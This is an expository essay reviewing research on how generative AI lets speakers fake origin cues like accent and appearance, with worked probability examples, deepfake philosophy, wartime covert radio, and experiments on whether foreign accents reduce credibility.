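# How generative media removes the cues audiences use to judge where a speaker comes from

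## Why audiences judge where a speaker comes from

On New Year's Day 1986, American president Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev addressed each other's countries on television. Viewers knew they were listening to the leader of a rival power and could discount the speech accordingly.

Most foreign speakers are introduced less fully, so audiences work out for themselves where they come from. They go by accent, face, phrasing and the street visible behind the speaker, and sometimes they trust the message less as a result. Generative AI, which produces text, images, voices and video on request, now lets a speaker change these features cheaply. It also lets a publisher do without a human speaker, as the makers of Iran's Lego-style videos did by using animated toy figures.

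The *origin* of a speaker or publisher is the country or community they actually belong to or act for. An *origin cue* is any feature an audience uses to infer it. *Source credibility* is how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a source to be. Belonging to a country and acting for it usually go together, but a man who grew up in London can work for the German government. His accent reveals where he grew up, though a listener worried about his motives would rather know who employs him.

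Audiences tend to confuse where a speaker comes from with whether the speaker is a real person and whether the claim is true. A foreign ministry's spokesman is real, openly foreign and sometimes right. A local broadcaster may use a *synthetic presenter*, a realistic speaker whose face or voice comes from AI, to read an accurate weather forecast. A native-born neighbour talking into a phone can lie. So viewers who are told that AI made a video still don't know who paid for it, and viewers who are told that a foreign government runs an account still don't know whether its figures are correct.

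### Cues as shortcuts

Research on persuasion offers one explanation of why people judge a message by features of the speaker. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) places people on a continuum according to how much thought they give a message. People who think hard weigh the arguments, while those who think little rely on the first plausible piece of evidence or on something about the speaker. Petty's slides on the National Cancer Institute website (2020) give the example of a speaker's attractiveness, which people may use when they think little but would see as irrelevant if they thought more.

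The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar account, the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing is the effortful examination of a message, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain that it is unlikely unless a person is both able and motivated to do it. Heuristic processing takes little knowledge or time. It applies a *heuristic*, a quick rule of judgment, to something easy to notice, such as whether the speaker is an expert. "People from there are on the other side" is also a heuristic, applied to where the speaker comes from.

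Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message from a likable or an unlikable communicator who gave either two arguments or six. Readers who expected to discuss the topic at a later session were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Readers who expected to discuss a different topic responded to likability instead. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cited two earlier studies in which a communicator's credibility likewise had more influence on people with little at stake. None of these studies varied the speaker's country. Extending the finding from likability to accent is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since both are easy to notice and neither is part of the argument.

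Even attentive people sometimes judge a message by its source, as Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran found in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*. Their readers saw a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, only credibility affected readers' attitudes. When the task seemed important and the message clearly contradicted what the source's credibility would suggest, only content affected them. But when the task seemed important and the message was ambiguous, credibility mattered again, partly because it influenced careful readers' judgement of the arguments. Claims about foreign affairs are often ambiguous in this way. A viewer at home who wants to know who shelled a hospital can think hard about the reports and still have to decide whom to believe.

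### When origin is evidence

The persuasion models describe a habit but leave open whether it is sensible. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that it can be. The title refers to the mental mechanisms that guard people against misinformation from others. On this account, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it with this particular audience. Both vary with topic and circumstance, so ideally a listener would reassess trust each time, but that takes effort and people commonly rely on general impressions instead. In one study the paper describes, people rated faces for trustworthiness after a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those made by other people with no time limit.

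Researchers disagree about whether people are vigilant by default. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave participants invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Distracted participants later tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people accept a statement first and check it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about Monishnas. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. If that is right, listeners are likely to attend to a speaker's origin when they see something at stake, and to ignore it when they are half-listening to a clip on a subject that does not concern them.

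A speaker's origin bears on both conditions for reliability, benevolence and competence. Someone acting for a government may gain from misleading the audience. People also know the places they live in, so a local accent should raise a listener's confidence in a claim about the price of bread in Tehran. Sperber and colleagues add that people, even trained ones, are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. Knowing whose interests a speaker serves may therefore be more useful than watching how they behave.

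The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, when its source has no bearing on its truth. Whether it is a mistake to judge a claim by its source depends on how much the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Suppose a foreign outlet reports that a bridge in your town is unsafe. If it links to the town's own inspection report, you can read the report, and the outlet's nationality has no bearing on whether the bridge is safe. If it cites unnamed engineers, you are relying on its honesty, and it matters who runs it. The source can also matter even when readers can check every story, because an outlet can mislead by choosing which true things to report, for instance by covering every unsafe bridge in one country and none in another. Checking each story will not expose the selection, but knowing the publisher's interests gives you a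 reason to look for it.

Even where a speaker's origin is relevant, cues to it can mislead. An exile with a strong accent may be the fiercest critic of the government she fled, and a listener who takes her accent as a sign of allegiance would be wrong. When prejudice leads listeners to give such speakers less credence than they deserve, philosophers call it *testimonial injustice*. An accent may also make listeners believe a speaker less because her speech is harder to follow, whatever they think of her motives. Psychologists have tested this in experiments.

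### What made the cues hard to fake

A cue to a speaker's origin is useful only if people from elsewhere cannot easily produce it. Economists and biologists study this in signalling theory. Its core prediction, which *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) traces to the economist Michael Spence, is that a signal becomes more credible as it takes more effort or money to send. The most important factor is how much harder the signal is for dishonest senders to produce than for honest ones. Locals have a local accent without trying, while foreigners need years to acquire one and many never do.

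The philosophers Atencia-Linares and Artiga, in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), describe several things that keep animal signals honest: sender and receiver may share an interest, the signal may take a lot of resources to fake, others may punish cheats, or the signaller's body may limit what it can send. Funnel-web spiders illustrate this last limit. Rivals for a web vibrate it, the vibration depends on weight, and a spider outweighed by a tenth or more retreats. A light spider can do little to seem heavier, but a researcher could make it win by fixing a weight to its back. A speaker's upbringing and habits of articulation similarly constrain their accent, and voice-changing software gets around that constraint, as the added weight does for the spider.

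| Origin cue | Why it goes with origin | What imitating it took before generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | People acquire it young, and few adults shed it completely | Years of practice, or hiring a native speaker |
| Appearance | Faces, dress and grooming differ between populations, though loosely | Finding a suitable person willing to appear |
| Idiom | Slang and passing references come from daily life in a place | Long residence, or a local editor |
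| Name | Parents follow local custom | Almost nothing, for an online account |
| Setting | A camera records what stands in front of it | Travel, a film set or skilled editing |
| Production style | Studios in a country share habits of graphics, pacing and music | Staff who know local television |

The name is the one cue that has always been easy to fake, and internet users have long been suspicious of claims that are easy to fake. In 2002, Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks explained this suspicion with the *warranting principle*, which holds that people rely more on information about a person when it seems "immune to manipulation by the person to whom it refers". *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues, 2009) tested the principle with mock Facebook profiles on which the owner's statements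 and friends' comments could conflict. In an experiment on physical attractiveness, with 125 participants, the friends' comments overrode the owner's statements. An experiment on extraversion, with 115 participants, was less clear because it found both the warranting effect and signs that readers were simply giving extra weight to negative remarks.

Accent and face used to be evidence of origin that a speaker could not readily edit, like what friends post on someone's profile. An accent that software can set from a menu is closer to what the profile's owner writes.

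### A worked example

The *diagnostic value* of a cue is how much it should change a belief. It is measured by how much more often the cue appears when the belief is true than when it is false. An example with invented numbers shows what happens to a listener when that value falls.

Suppose 1,000 people speak publicly on an issue, and 50 of them (5%) are covert foreign agents. Forty of the agents (80%) have a noticeable foreign accent, as do 95 (10%) of the other 950 speakers. Of the 135 speakers with an accent, 40 are agents, so hearing an accent raises the chance that a speaker is an agent from 5% to about 30%. Of the 865 speakers without one, ten are agents, so hearing no accent lowers the chance to about 1.2%. The accent is a strong cue because it is eight times as common among agents as among everyone else.

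If the agents sound local, so that only 10% of them have an accent, then 5 agents and 95 others have one, while 45 agents and 855 others do not. The chance that a speaker is an agent is 5% with or without an accent, the same as before anyone spoke. The accent therefore has a diagnostic value of one, meaning it doesn't help the audience tell agents from others.

A listener who has not adjusted her estimates still assumes a 1.2% chance that a speaker with a local accent is an agent. She therefore expects about ten agents among the 900 speakers who sound local, but there are 45. She also gives each of the 100 accented speakers a 30% chance of being an agent, although 95 of them are honest. So she still suspects honest foreigners and immigrants but no longer suspects most of the agents.

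| Share of agents with an accent | Chance that an accented speaker is an agent | Chance that an unaccented speaker is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 0% | 0% | 5.5% |

The bottom row has a slightly odd implication. If every agent uses a flawless local voice, a foreign accent shows that the speaker is not an agent, so a sensible listener would trust strangers with foreign accents slightly more than other strangers.

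This result depends heavily on the starting figure of 5%. If only one speaker in 200 is an agent, hearing the accent in its original, strong form raises the chance that the speaker is an agent to about 4%, and 96% of accented speakers are honest. Where agents are rare, even a highly diagnostic cue can point to innocent people nearly every time.

Zhu and Molnar have some evidence on whether people allow for the possibility of AI when they judge a message. They showed 647 American participants emails in four imagined situations. Some learned that the sender had written the email, some that AI had generated it, some that AI might have been involved, and some heard nothing about AI. Disclosed AI use badly damaged impressions of the sender. If readers who heard nothing had allowed for the possibility of AI, their impressions should have fallen between those of readers who knew a person had written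 the email and those who knew AI had, in proportion to how likely they thought AI use was. Instead their impressions were almost identical to those of readers who knew a person had written it, even though 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The study concerned effort and sincerity in email, so it supports only by analogy the idea that listeners fail to adjust when judging where a speaker comes from. People who have read about foreign campaigns might be quicker to doubt a voice than an apology from a colleague.

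### Recordings as evidence

The same arithmetic underlies a philosophical debate about *deepfakes*, realistic recordings made with machine learning that usually show people saying or doing things they never said or did. People trust video partly because faking it used to be expensive and slow, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that cheap fakes reduce the amount of information videos carry.

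In this argument, a recording carries the information that an event happened if such a recording is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how much information it carries, and that ratio is the diagnostic value in the worked example. Fallis compares deepfakes with harmless snakes that share the bright bands of the venomous coral snake. As the harmless snakes multiply, the bands become weaker evidence of venom, although coral snakes have not changed. In an example from Atencia-Linares and Artiga, a video of a politician committing a crime was once 90% likely to be true and, now that fakes exist, is 50% likely. The odds have fallen from nine to one to even, so if such crimes are as common as before, the video has a ninth of its former diagnostic value.

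Fallis was writing about events, but the reasoning also applies to speakers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, extends it to "fake people", meaning paid commenters with invented identities and automated accounts that pose as human. He adds that the harm a fake does depends on its audience, since a specialist can tell a coral snake from a harmless one and a novice cannot. Similarly, a native speaker may notice a flaw in an accent that would convince a foreigner. Harris also argues that where convincing fakes are probable, a person may fail to gain knowledge even from a genuine recording. A truthful local witness is therefore less able to inform her audience when impostors can sound like her, even if none has yet tried.

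Most of what people know, they know because someone told them. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) argues that recordings help keep such testimony reliable. Sometimes they correct false testimony directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, then resigned soon after the release of a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, the effect is passive. People who know that a phone may be recording take more care over what they say, even if they are not especially honest. Convincing fakes weaken both effects because a speaker can dismiss a true recording as fake. Video has provided a similar check on identity, since asking an online acquaintance to turn on the camera was a rough but useful way to find out whether he was who he claimed to be.

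Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the loss is serious. Part of their reply is that honest recording was still easier than convincing fakery when they wrote, because a good deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, plenty of time and a large stock of footage. They conceded that the signal could fail if honest and dishonest images became equally easy to make. For videos of a person talking to a camera, that concession now matters more than the point about difficulty, since widely available tools can turn a typed script into a presentable speaker.

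Another part of their reply has held up better. Whether to keep trusting a signal depends on how much harm mistakes do as well as on how common they are. If most fakes are funny cat videos, believing them does little harm, and a viewer who stopped trusting all video would lose far more. That is a good reason to keep trusting video in general, but it is less reassuring for covert political speech. Any one viewer loses almost nothing by being wrong about where a stranger in a clip comes from, so she has little reason to become more careful, and the harm falls on the public debate she shares with millions of others.

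### Native voices for hire

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, objects to the more catastrophic predictions because people were manipulating photographs long before deepfakes. Broadcasters also manipulated cues to a speaker's origin long before generative media, and the clearest cases come from the Second World War. Germany broadcast to Britain in English through William Joyce, whom listeners nicknamed Lord Haw-Haw. Joyce was born in New York and grew up in Ireland and England. His programmes were openly German, so his familiar voice did not hide who was behind them. The New British Broadcasting Station, however, transmitted from Germany from 1940 while claiming to be run by dissidents inside Britain.

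The British did the same in reverse. In May 1941 a team under the journalist Sefton Delmer opened Gustav Siegfried Eins, which posed as an illegal transmitter inside Germany. Its star, "the Chief", sounded like an old-fashioned Prussian officer disgusted by corrupt Nazi officials. The German exile Peter Seckelmann played him from a studio in England.

The speakers on these stations had authentic accents, but listeners who took the accent as a sign of allegiance were misled, because the speakers belonged to one country and worked for another. A government could always deceive listeners this way if it found the right person. Listeners were protected because such people were scarce. Each one had to be an exile, a prisoner or a traitor, could speak for only so many hours a day, and usually served an audience in a single language. Some were severely punished, which helps keep signals reliable.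 Britain hanged Joyce for treason in January 1946.

Harris observes that new tools for making fakes mainly make an old ability easier and cheaper, and this applies to faking where a speaker comes from. A station that once relied on an exile to sound local can now use a script and a software subscription. One office can run hundreds of local-sounding speakers, each with a different face, where a wartime station had a handful of voices that regular listeners came to know. The same script can go out in a dozen languages on the same afternoon. The presenter does not exist and the staff never leave home, so nobody need stand trial. Speakers of small languages may notice the change most, if the software handles their language well, because a foreign service that could always hire an English speaker might once have found nobody who could pass as an Estonian.

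## Whether a foreign accent makes statements less believed

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tested whether listeners believe foreign speakers less simply because they are harder to understand. Thirty native speakers of American English heard trivia statements, such as the claim that giraffes can go longer without water than camels. The experimenter explained that the speakers were only reading out sentences she had given them, so the speakers' motives could not matter.

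To make the setup convincing, the researchers first had participants record five statements themselves, supposedly for future participants, and told them only afterwards which ones were true. Participants then heard 45 statements from nine speakers: three native speakers, three with mild accents (first languages Polish, Turkish and Austrian German) and three with heavy accents (Korean, Turkish and Italian). Two more native speakers read extra statements so that the accents would stand out less. Participants marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the researchers measured the distance from the false end.

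Listeners' marks averaged 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones. The middle of the line is 7 cm, so listeners leaned slightly towards believing the native speakers and were almost exactly undecided about the others. The gap between native and accented speakers was modest, at about 5% of the line. HealthDay's *Does a Foreign Accent Hurt Credibility?* (2010) gave the native figure as 7.5 and reported that heavier accents earned lower scores, but the difference between mild and heavy accents was too small to be meaningful.

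In a second experiment, the researchers told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech is believed less. These listeners heard each speaker's statements together and rated how hard that speaker was to understand. Their truth ratings averaged 7.47 cm for native speakers, 7.52 cm for mild accents and 6.9 cm for heavy accents. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that people try to correct for the difficulty once they know about it, but succeed only when the accent is mild. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The effect of the warning appears only when the two experiments are compared, and Lev-Ari and Keysar say that differences in procedure rule out a direct comparison. Both experiments also used the same three speakers for each kind of accent, so one unconvincing voice could have affected the results considerably.

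### Difficulty or prejudice

Lev-Ari and Keysar explain their result by *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in a message. People tend to treat ease as a sign of truth. In earlier experiments they cite, readers judged "Woes unite foes" more accurate than "Woes unite enemies", and were more likely to believe that Osorno is in Chile when the colour of the print made the sentence easier to read. The habit may come from experience, since people repeat true statements more often than false ones and repetition makes a statement easier to process. Psychologists call the tendency to believe familiar statements the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

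The rival explanation is prejudice. An accent marks the speaker as an outsider, and listeners judge what she says by what they think of outsiders. Lev-Ari and Keysar argue that prejudice could not have affected their results, because the speakers were only relaying messages and listeners could not identify their native languages. This argument is not decisive, because someone can hear that a speaker is foreign without knowing that she is Turkish, and a stereotype that comes to mind automatically might affect a judgement even when the listener knows it is irrelevant.

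The two explanations make different predictions, and researchers have since tested most of them.

| Situation | If listeners mistake difficulty for falsehood | If listeners distrust outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A native speaker talks over background noise | They believe her less | Noise makes no difference |
| Listeners get used to a foreign accent | The penalty shrinks | Most of the penalty remains |
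| Listeners read a statement by a foreigner | There is no penalty | The penalty remains |
| Two foreign accents are equally clear, but one belongs to a disliked group | The penalties are equal | The disliked group pays more |

### Noise and practice

Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, began by trying to extend the fluency explanation to noise, reasoning that if people believe statements less when they are harder to understand, noise should lower belief too. They played trivia statements from a native speaker to 26 students over white noise, and to two other groups, of 12 and 13, over a babble of voices. Other listeners confirmed that louder noise generally made the statements harder to understand, but it hardly changed the truth ratings. The groups were very small, though, and the experiment had no noise-free statements for comparison.

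Souza and Markman then tested accents directly. Sixty-five students heard trivia from a native English speaker, two Brazilians and two Koreans, and believed them all about equally. The trivia may have bored the students, or the accents may have been easy enough to follow, so they ran another test with recorded product reviews. Listeners who rated the reviews for difficulty gave the foreign speakers 3.54 on a seven-point scale and the native speakers 1.05. Sixty students then guessed what each product should cost. Favourable reviews raised their guesses from 17% of the way up the price range to 44%, so they were clearly paying attention, but the reviewer's accent made no difference.

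The best evidence for the fluency explanation comes from an experiment on practice with an accent. In Grabka and Lev-Ari's *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, 220 native speakers of British English listened to eight short stories, told either by British speakers or by speakers with a Polish accent. Everyone then rated the believability of 50 trivia statements, half in each accent, on a 100-point scale. Listeners who had heard the British stories gave British speakers about 60 and Polish speakers about 38. Listeners who had heard the Polish-accented stories gave them 58 and 44, so practice cut the gap from 22 points to 14.

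At the end, everyone transcribed sentences from Polish-accented speakers, and the listeners with practice got more of the words right. Grabka and Lev-Ari calculated that better comprehension accounted for 90.1% of the effect of practice on belief. But the test sentences came from the Polish-accented stories, so half of the participants had already heard the recordings they were transcribing, and memory may explain some of their advantage.

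Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same recordings in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, and published their plan before collecting the data. They analysed the answers of 216 people in England. The average ratings for British and Polish-accented speakers, with and without practice, all fell between 53.20 and 54.83. Neither accent nor practice made a difference, including when the researchers adjusted for people who had used only part of the scale and when they excluded participants who had been slow, knew some Polish or had mainly non-British friends.

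Barlow and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict the fluency explanation. Their listeners had no trouble with the accent. Those without practice correctly wrote down about 50 of the 60 scored words, compared with 36 in the original study. If listeners don't find the speech difficult, difficulty can't make them believe it less. Many Poles live in Britain, so the online volunteers in 2022 may have been used to the accent.

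That explanation is limited, because the original listeners who had practised scored about 52 words and still rated Polish speakers 14 points lower. Memory may have inflated their scores, so that they understood new Polish-accented sentences less well than the scores suggest, or something other than difficulty may have lowered their ratings. The original gap of 22 points is also suspiciously large, more than four times the 2010 gap as a share of the scale. Other researchers using the same recordings ought to find at least some effect if it is that large.

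Barlow and colleagues also tested the prejudice explanation by asking participants how far they agreed with stereotypes about Polish migrants, such as that they take British workers' jobs. Participants who agreed more gave lower truth ratings to all speakers, including the British ones, so self-reported prejudice did not predict a particular distrust of Polish-accented statements.

### Other languages and other listeners

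Studies elsewhere have mostly found no penalty. In Switzerland, Ladina Stocker translated the 2010 statements and played them to French and Swiss-German speakers in a range of accents. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017), in *Credibility of Native and Non-Native Speakers of English Revisited*, report that accent did not affect her listeners' truth ratings, but that when she afterwards asked the same people which accents went with words such as "credible", they favoured their own group. Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021), in *Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?*, also found no penalty for foreign accents among native French speakers. Bazzi, Brouwer and Foucart replaced trivia with personal criticism, such as "Your arms are so weak!", and matching praise. Spanish listeners found both kinds of remark as truthful in a foreign accent as in a native one.

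Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl found that 121 students of English in Prague and Łódź, none of them native speakers, believed native speakers more than non-native ones overall. The students believed British speakers much more than Czech speakers, but their belief in American and Czech speakers did not differ reliably. Even the Czech students believed British speakers more than people with their own accent. Difficulty understanding the accent is a poor explanation for this, since Czechs should find Czech-accented English easy to follow. The prestige of British English among people studying it seems a better guess.

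*Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) also reports a null result, with a larger set of voices. The study used recordings of twenty native speakers of Italian and twenty strongly accented foreigners from 16 countries. Earlier experiments had usually mixed native and foreign voices, which invites listeners to compare the two groups. Here thirty people heard only Italians and thirty heard only foreigners. They listened to 40 statements, did arithmetic for five minutes, then rated those statements and 40 new ones from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.58 from Italians and 3.50 from foreigners, while repeated ones averaged 4.17 and 4.15. Repetition raised ratings, as it usually does, by about seven times the effect of accent on new statements. The accent effect was not statistically significant, but with so few listeners the study could have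 missed a penalty as small as the one in 2010.

Another 109 people rated the voices on eleven personal traits. They gave foreign speakers lower marks on eight, including competence (4.69 against 5.2 out of 7) and honesty (4.14 against 4.72). These ratings did not help predict how far listeners had believed each voice. So people thought less of the foreign speakers but believed their statements about as much.

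One reason may be that listeners make allowances for foreign speakers. In an earlier experiment, Lorenzoni and colleagues gave participants written trivia along with short biographies of a native and a foreign speaker. Participants were more inclined to believe the foreigner's statements. An accent can't make written text harder to process, so the fluency explanation predicts no difference here, and prejudice would lead people to believe the foreigner less. Lorenzoni and colleagues suggest that people assume a foreigner knows things they don't. They raise the possibility that in speech this leniency and the difficulty of processing an accent offset each other, which would make the overall effects small and inconsistent.

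*Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age* (2024), a German study, offers some indirect support. In one experiment, adults with foreign accents and native German children both averaged 5.9 on a 14-point scale. In another, children scored 6.7 and native adults 6.3. The researchers think listeners are lenient towards anyone still mastering the language. However, they did not directly compare adults with foreign accents to native adults, and listeners may just like children.

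### When an accent helps

An accent can even make a speaker more believable. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Kuyucu (2025) played short stories about summer holidays to 137 Turkish adults, most of whom said their own accent was close to the standard Istanbul one. The speakers had a standard accent, a standard accent with added noise, an Italian accent or an Eastern Anatolian one. Listeners rated the speakers with non-standard accents as less competent but more truthful, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Kuyucu had expected them to find the standard accent more truthful.

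Kuyucu attributes the advantage to warmth, since listeners found the non-standard speakers warmer, and warmer speakers seemed more truthful. *Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), a conference summary of the work, reports the same pattern. But in Kuyucu's own analysis, these speakers gained 0.10 points from seeming warmer and lost the same amount from seeming less competent, which leaves most of the advantage unexplained. Some of it may come from the materials, since each accent had only two speakers and each speaker told one story. Kuyucu had matched the stories for believability in a pilot study, but with so few of them a small mismatch could still matter.

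It is still plausible that warmth counts for more in some contexts than in others. Kuyucu reports an earlier experiment with a colleague in which Turkish listeners found science news less plausible in an Eastern Anatolian accent. People want science news from a speaker who knows the subject, whereas for a story about somebody's holiday they mainly want a speaker who isn't making it up.

The studies used different scales, but dividing each gap by the length of its scale makes them roughly comparable.

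| Study | What listeners judged | Advantage of native or standard speakers, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, unwarned listeners | Trivia in English | About 5% |
| Grabka and Lev-Ari, without practice | Trivia in English | 22% |
| Grabka and Lev-Ari, after practice | Trivia in English | 14% |
| Barlow and colleagues | The same recordings | Under 2%, in either direction |
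| Lorenzoni and colleagues | Trivia in Italian | Under 2% |
| Kuyucu | Personal stories in Turkish | Between 6% and 7% in favour of the non-standard accents |

A foreign accent probably lowers belief in trivia statements by between nothing and 5% in most cases, and the 22% figure is probably an outlier. Neither difficulty in understanding the accent nor prejudice explains all the results. If difficulty were the main cause, noise should have lowered belief too, but it did not. The foreign speakers in Italy lost reputation but were not believed less, which suggests prejudice is not the main cause either.

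### How prejudice can cause difficulty

The two explanations may also be harder to separate than the experimenters assumed, because how difficult an accent seems depends partly on what the listener thinks of the speaker's group. Shum, Tse and Wright (2026), in *Comprehension under threat*, studied this in Hong Kong, where most people speak Cantonese and many regard the spread of Putonghua, the official language of mainland China, as a political issue. Between 2018 and 2020 they asked 691 students, all native Cantonese speakers, to rate recordings of a short passage about a sports event. They also asked how much the students saw mainland Chinese people as a threat to Hong Kong's resources and values.

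Students who felt more threatened found Cantonese with a mainland accent harder to understand. Each extra point on the five-point threat scale was associated with a 0.29-point drop in comprehensibility. Threat had no such link with ratings of native Cantonese speakers, or of anyone speaking Putonghua, so these students were not just harsher judges in general. They also rated the mainland accent as stronger, but only in the 2018 data and for mild accents. The researchers measured threat after the recordings and did not manipulate it, so they cannot say what caused what. They also did not ask whether the students believed the speakers.

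Other studies that Shum and colleagues review support the same conclusion. American listeners found a passage in standard American English more accented and harder to understand when it came with a picture of an Asian face. Instructors with a low opinion of international students' English said non-native speech was less comprehensible, but they transcribed it about as accurately as their colleagues did. In cases like these, a researcher who measures how hard listeners *say* an accent is to understand, and attributes the result to fluency, may be partly measuring prejudice.

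### Judging the speaker and judging the statement

The evidence on accent bias is much clearer for hiring than for truth ratings. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 estimates from studies with a total of 4,576 participants. Participants rated job candidates with a standard accent as more hireable than those without one, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen candidate with a standard accent would outscore a randomly chosen one without it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

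The bias was stronger for jobs that need a lot of communication, which the fluency explanation predicts and an employer might defend as reasonable. Other patterns fit that explanation badly. The bias was no larger when the accented candidates were harder to understand. It was related to how listeners saw the candidates' social status, and it was larger for women, and for foreign accents than for regional ones. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* reports exploratory evidence that difficulty understanding a candidate hurts her chances more when the listener thinks an accent reveals something about the speaker and is within the speaker's control.

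Accents reliably reduce people's chances of being hired but barely affect whether listeners believe them, most likely because the experiments test different judgments. Interviewers have to judge the person, and her accent comes to mind along with everything else about her. In the trivia experiments, the researchers took care to tell listeners that the speaker was irrelevant. A listener can think a speaker is poorly educated without knowing whether giraffes can go longer without water than camels, or having any reason to think she would get it wrong. The Italian study found this combination with a single set of voices.

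Statistics probably also explain some of the contrast. Most people rate unfamiliar trivia near the middle of the scale, which leaves little room for a bias to appear, and single experiments with a few dozen listeners often miss small effects. Pooling 139 estimates makes a moderate bias easy to see. Some impressions of a speaker may also offset each other when listeners judge truth, as warmth and competence did in Turkey, whereas an employer filling a skilled job cares mostly about competence.

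### From trivia to political messages

Voters judge speakers as well as statements, so the hiring results may be the better guide to part of an accent's effect in politics. Researchers played a one-minute campaign speech by a fictitious candidate to 757 people in Alabama and Connecticut, and PsyPost (2018) reported that listeners viewed a Southern accent negatively, even in the South. But sharing an accent with listeners does not always hurt a speaker. Munoz Suarez, in *Latino voice and politics*, found that 605 first-generation Latino voters in the United States liked fictional candidates with a Spanish accent more than those who spoke standard American English.

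An accent may also affect how many people pay attention. In ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026), the researcher Reihane Boghrati discusses her finding that speakers with non-native accents get less engagement than others who deliver the same content. A foreign speaker could lose influence this way even if everyone who listened believed her.

Listeners sometimes use a speaker's accent to interpret political statements. Bi, Marti and colleagues (2021), in *Judgement of political statements are influenced by speaker identity*, asked Americans to place statements on a scale from liberal to conservative. The same statements seemed more conservative in a Southern accent, and more liberal in an Australian accent, than in a generic American one. Someone who wants to pass as a local supporter of one party could use this by choosing an accent from a particular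 region, not just the right country.

Trivia experiments cannot show much about the distrust that matters most here. The 2010 study deliberately removed the two things that make a speaker's origin relevant, her knowledge and her motives, since someone reading a card about ants has no stake in the claim. Listeners who believe her as much as a native speaker might still doubt a foreign official's account of who shelled a hospital. If they believe her less, their mistake would hurt both an honest immigrant and a foreign agent, and it would give the public no real protection against the agent. Software that removes accents would eliminate this unfair penalty along with any useful warning.

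The length of the recordings also matters. Lorenzoni and colleagues used clips averaging three or four seconds, and they cite research in which less than a minute of listening to a foreign accent made it easier to process. Any loss of credibility caused by difficulty processing the accent should therefore fade over a ten-minute interview, but a loss caused by suspicion has no obvious reason to fade and might grow as the speaker's sympathies become clearer.

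Grant, Shahwan and colleagues, in *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, came closer to testing a real political message. Participants listened to a Palestinian delegate present a trust-building proposal, with the strength of his Arabic accent varied. They conclude that the accent can sway public opinion. Participants rated the delegate as easier and clearer to follow when he had no detectable accent than when he had a heavy one (5.68 against 5.25). They also saw him as less typical of Palestinians (3.79 against 4.45), even though they already knew which side he represented. The study looked at support for a proposal, though, and a person can oppose a proposal while believing every fact in it.

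None of the experiments above tests whether an accent protects people from foreign deception. Such a test would need speakers with and without a foreign accent to make the same factual claim about a disputed event, with an obvious reason to lie in some versions but not in others. An accent could help only if listeners connected it with the right country, which listeners in the 2010 study could not do.

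## How well people can tell a speaker's origin, or a synthetic speaker

Listeners usually find it easier to hear that a speaker is foreign than to work out where the speaker comes from. In *Psychogenic Foreign Accent Syndrome*, 15 raters listened to people speaking French and named each one's mother tongue. They recognised a native French speaker in 214 of 225 judgements. They mistook a Russian speaker for French only four times, but they named Russian in 64 judgements. Their other guesses were mostly Italian, Polish, Dutch or another European language.

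Some listeners misjudge even whether a speaker is native. *Perceptual Accent Rating and Attribution in Psychogenic FAS* concerns foreign accent syndrome, a rare condition in which people begin to sound foreign in their own language. Thirteen raters recognised an ordinary native speaker of French in 95% of clips, but one with the syndrome in only 24%. They took a German speaker for French in 34% of clips and for German in 10%.

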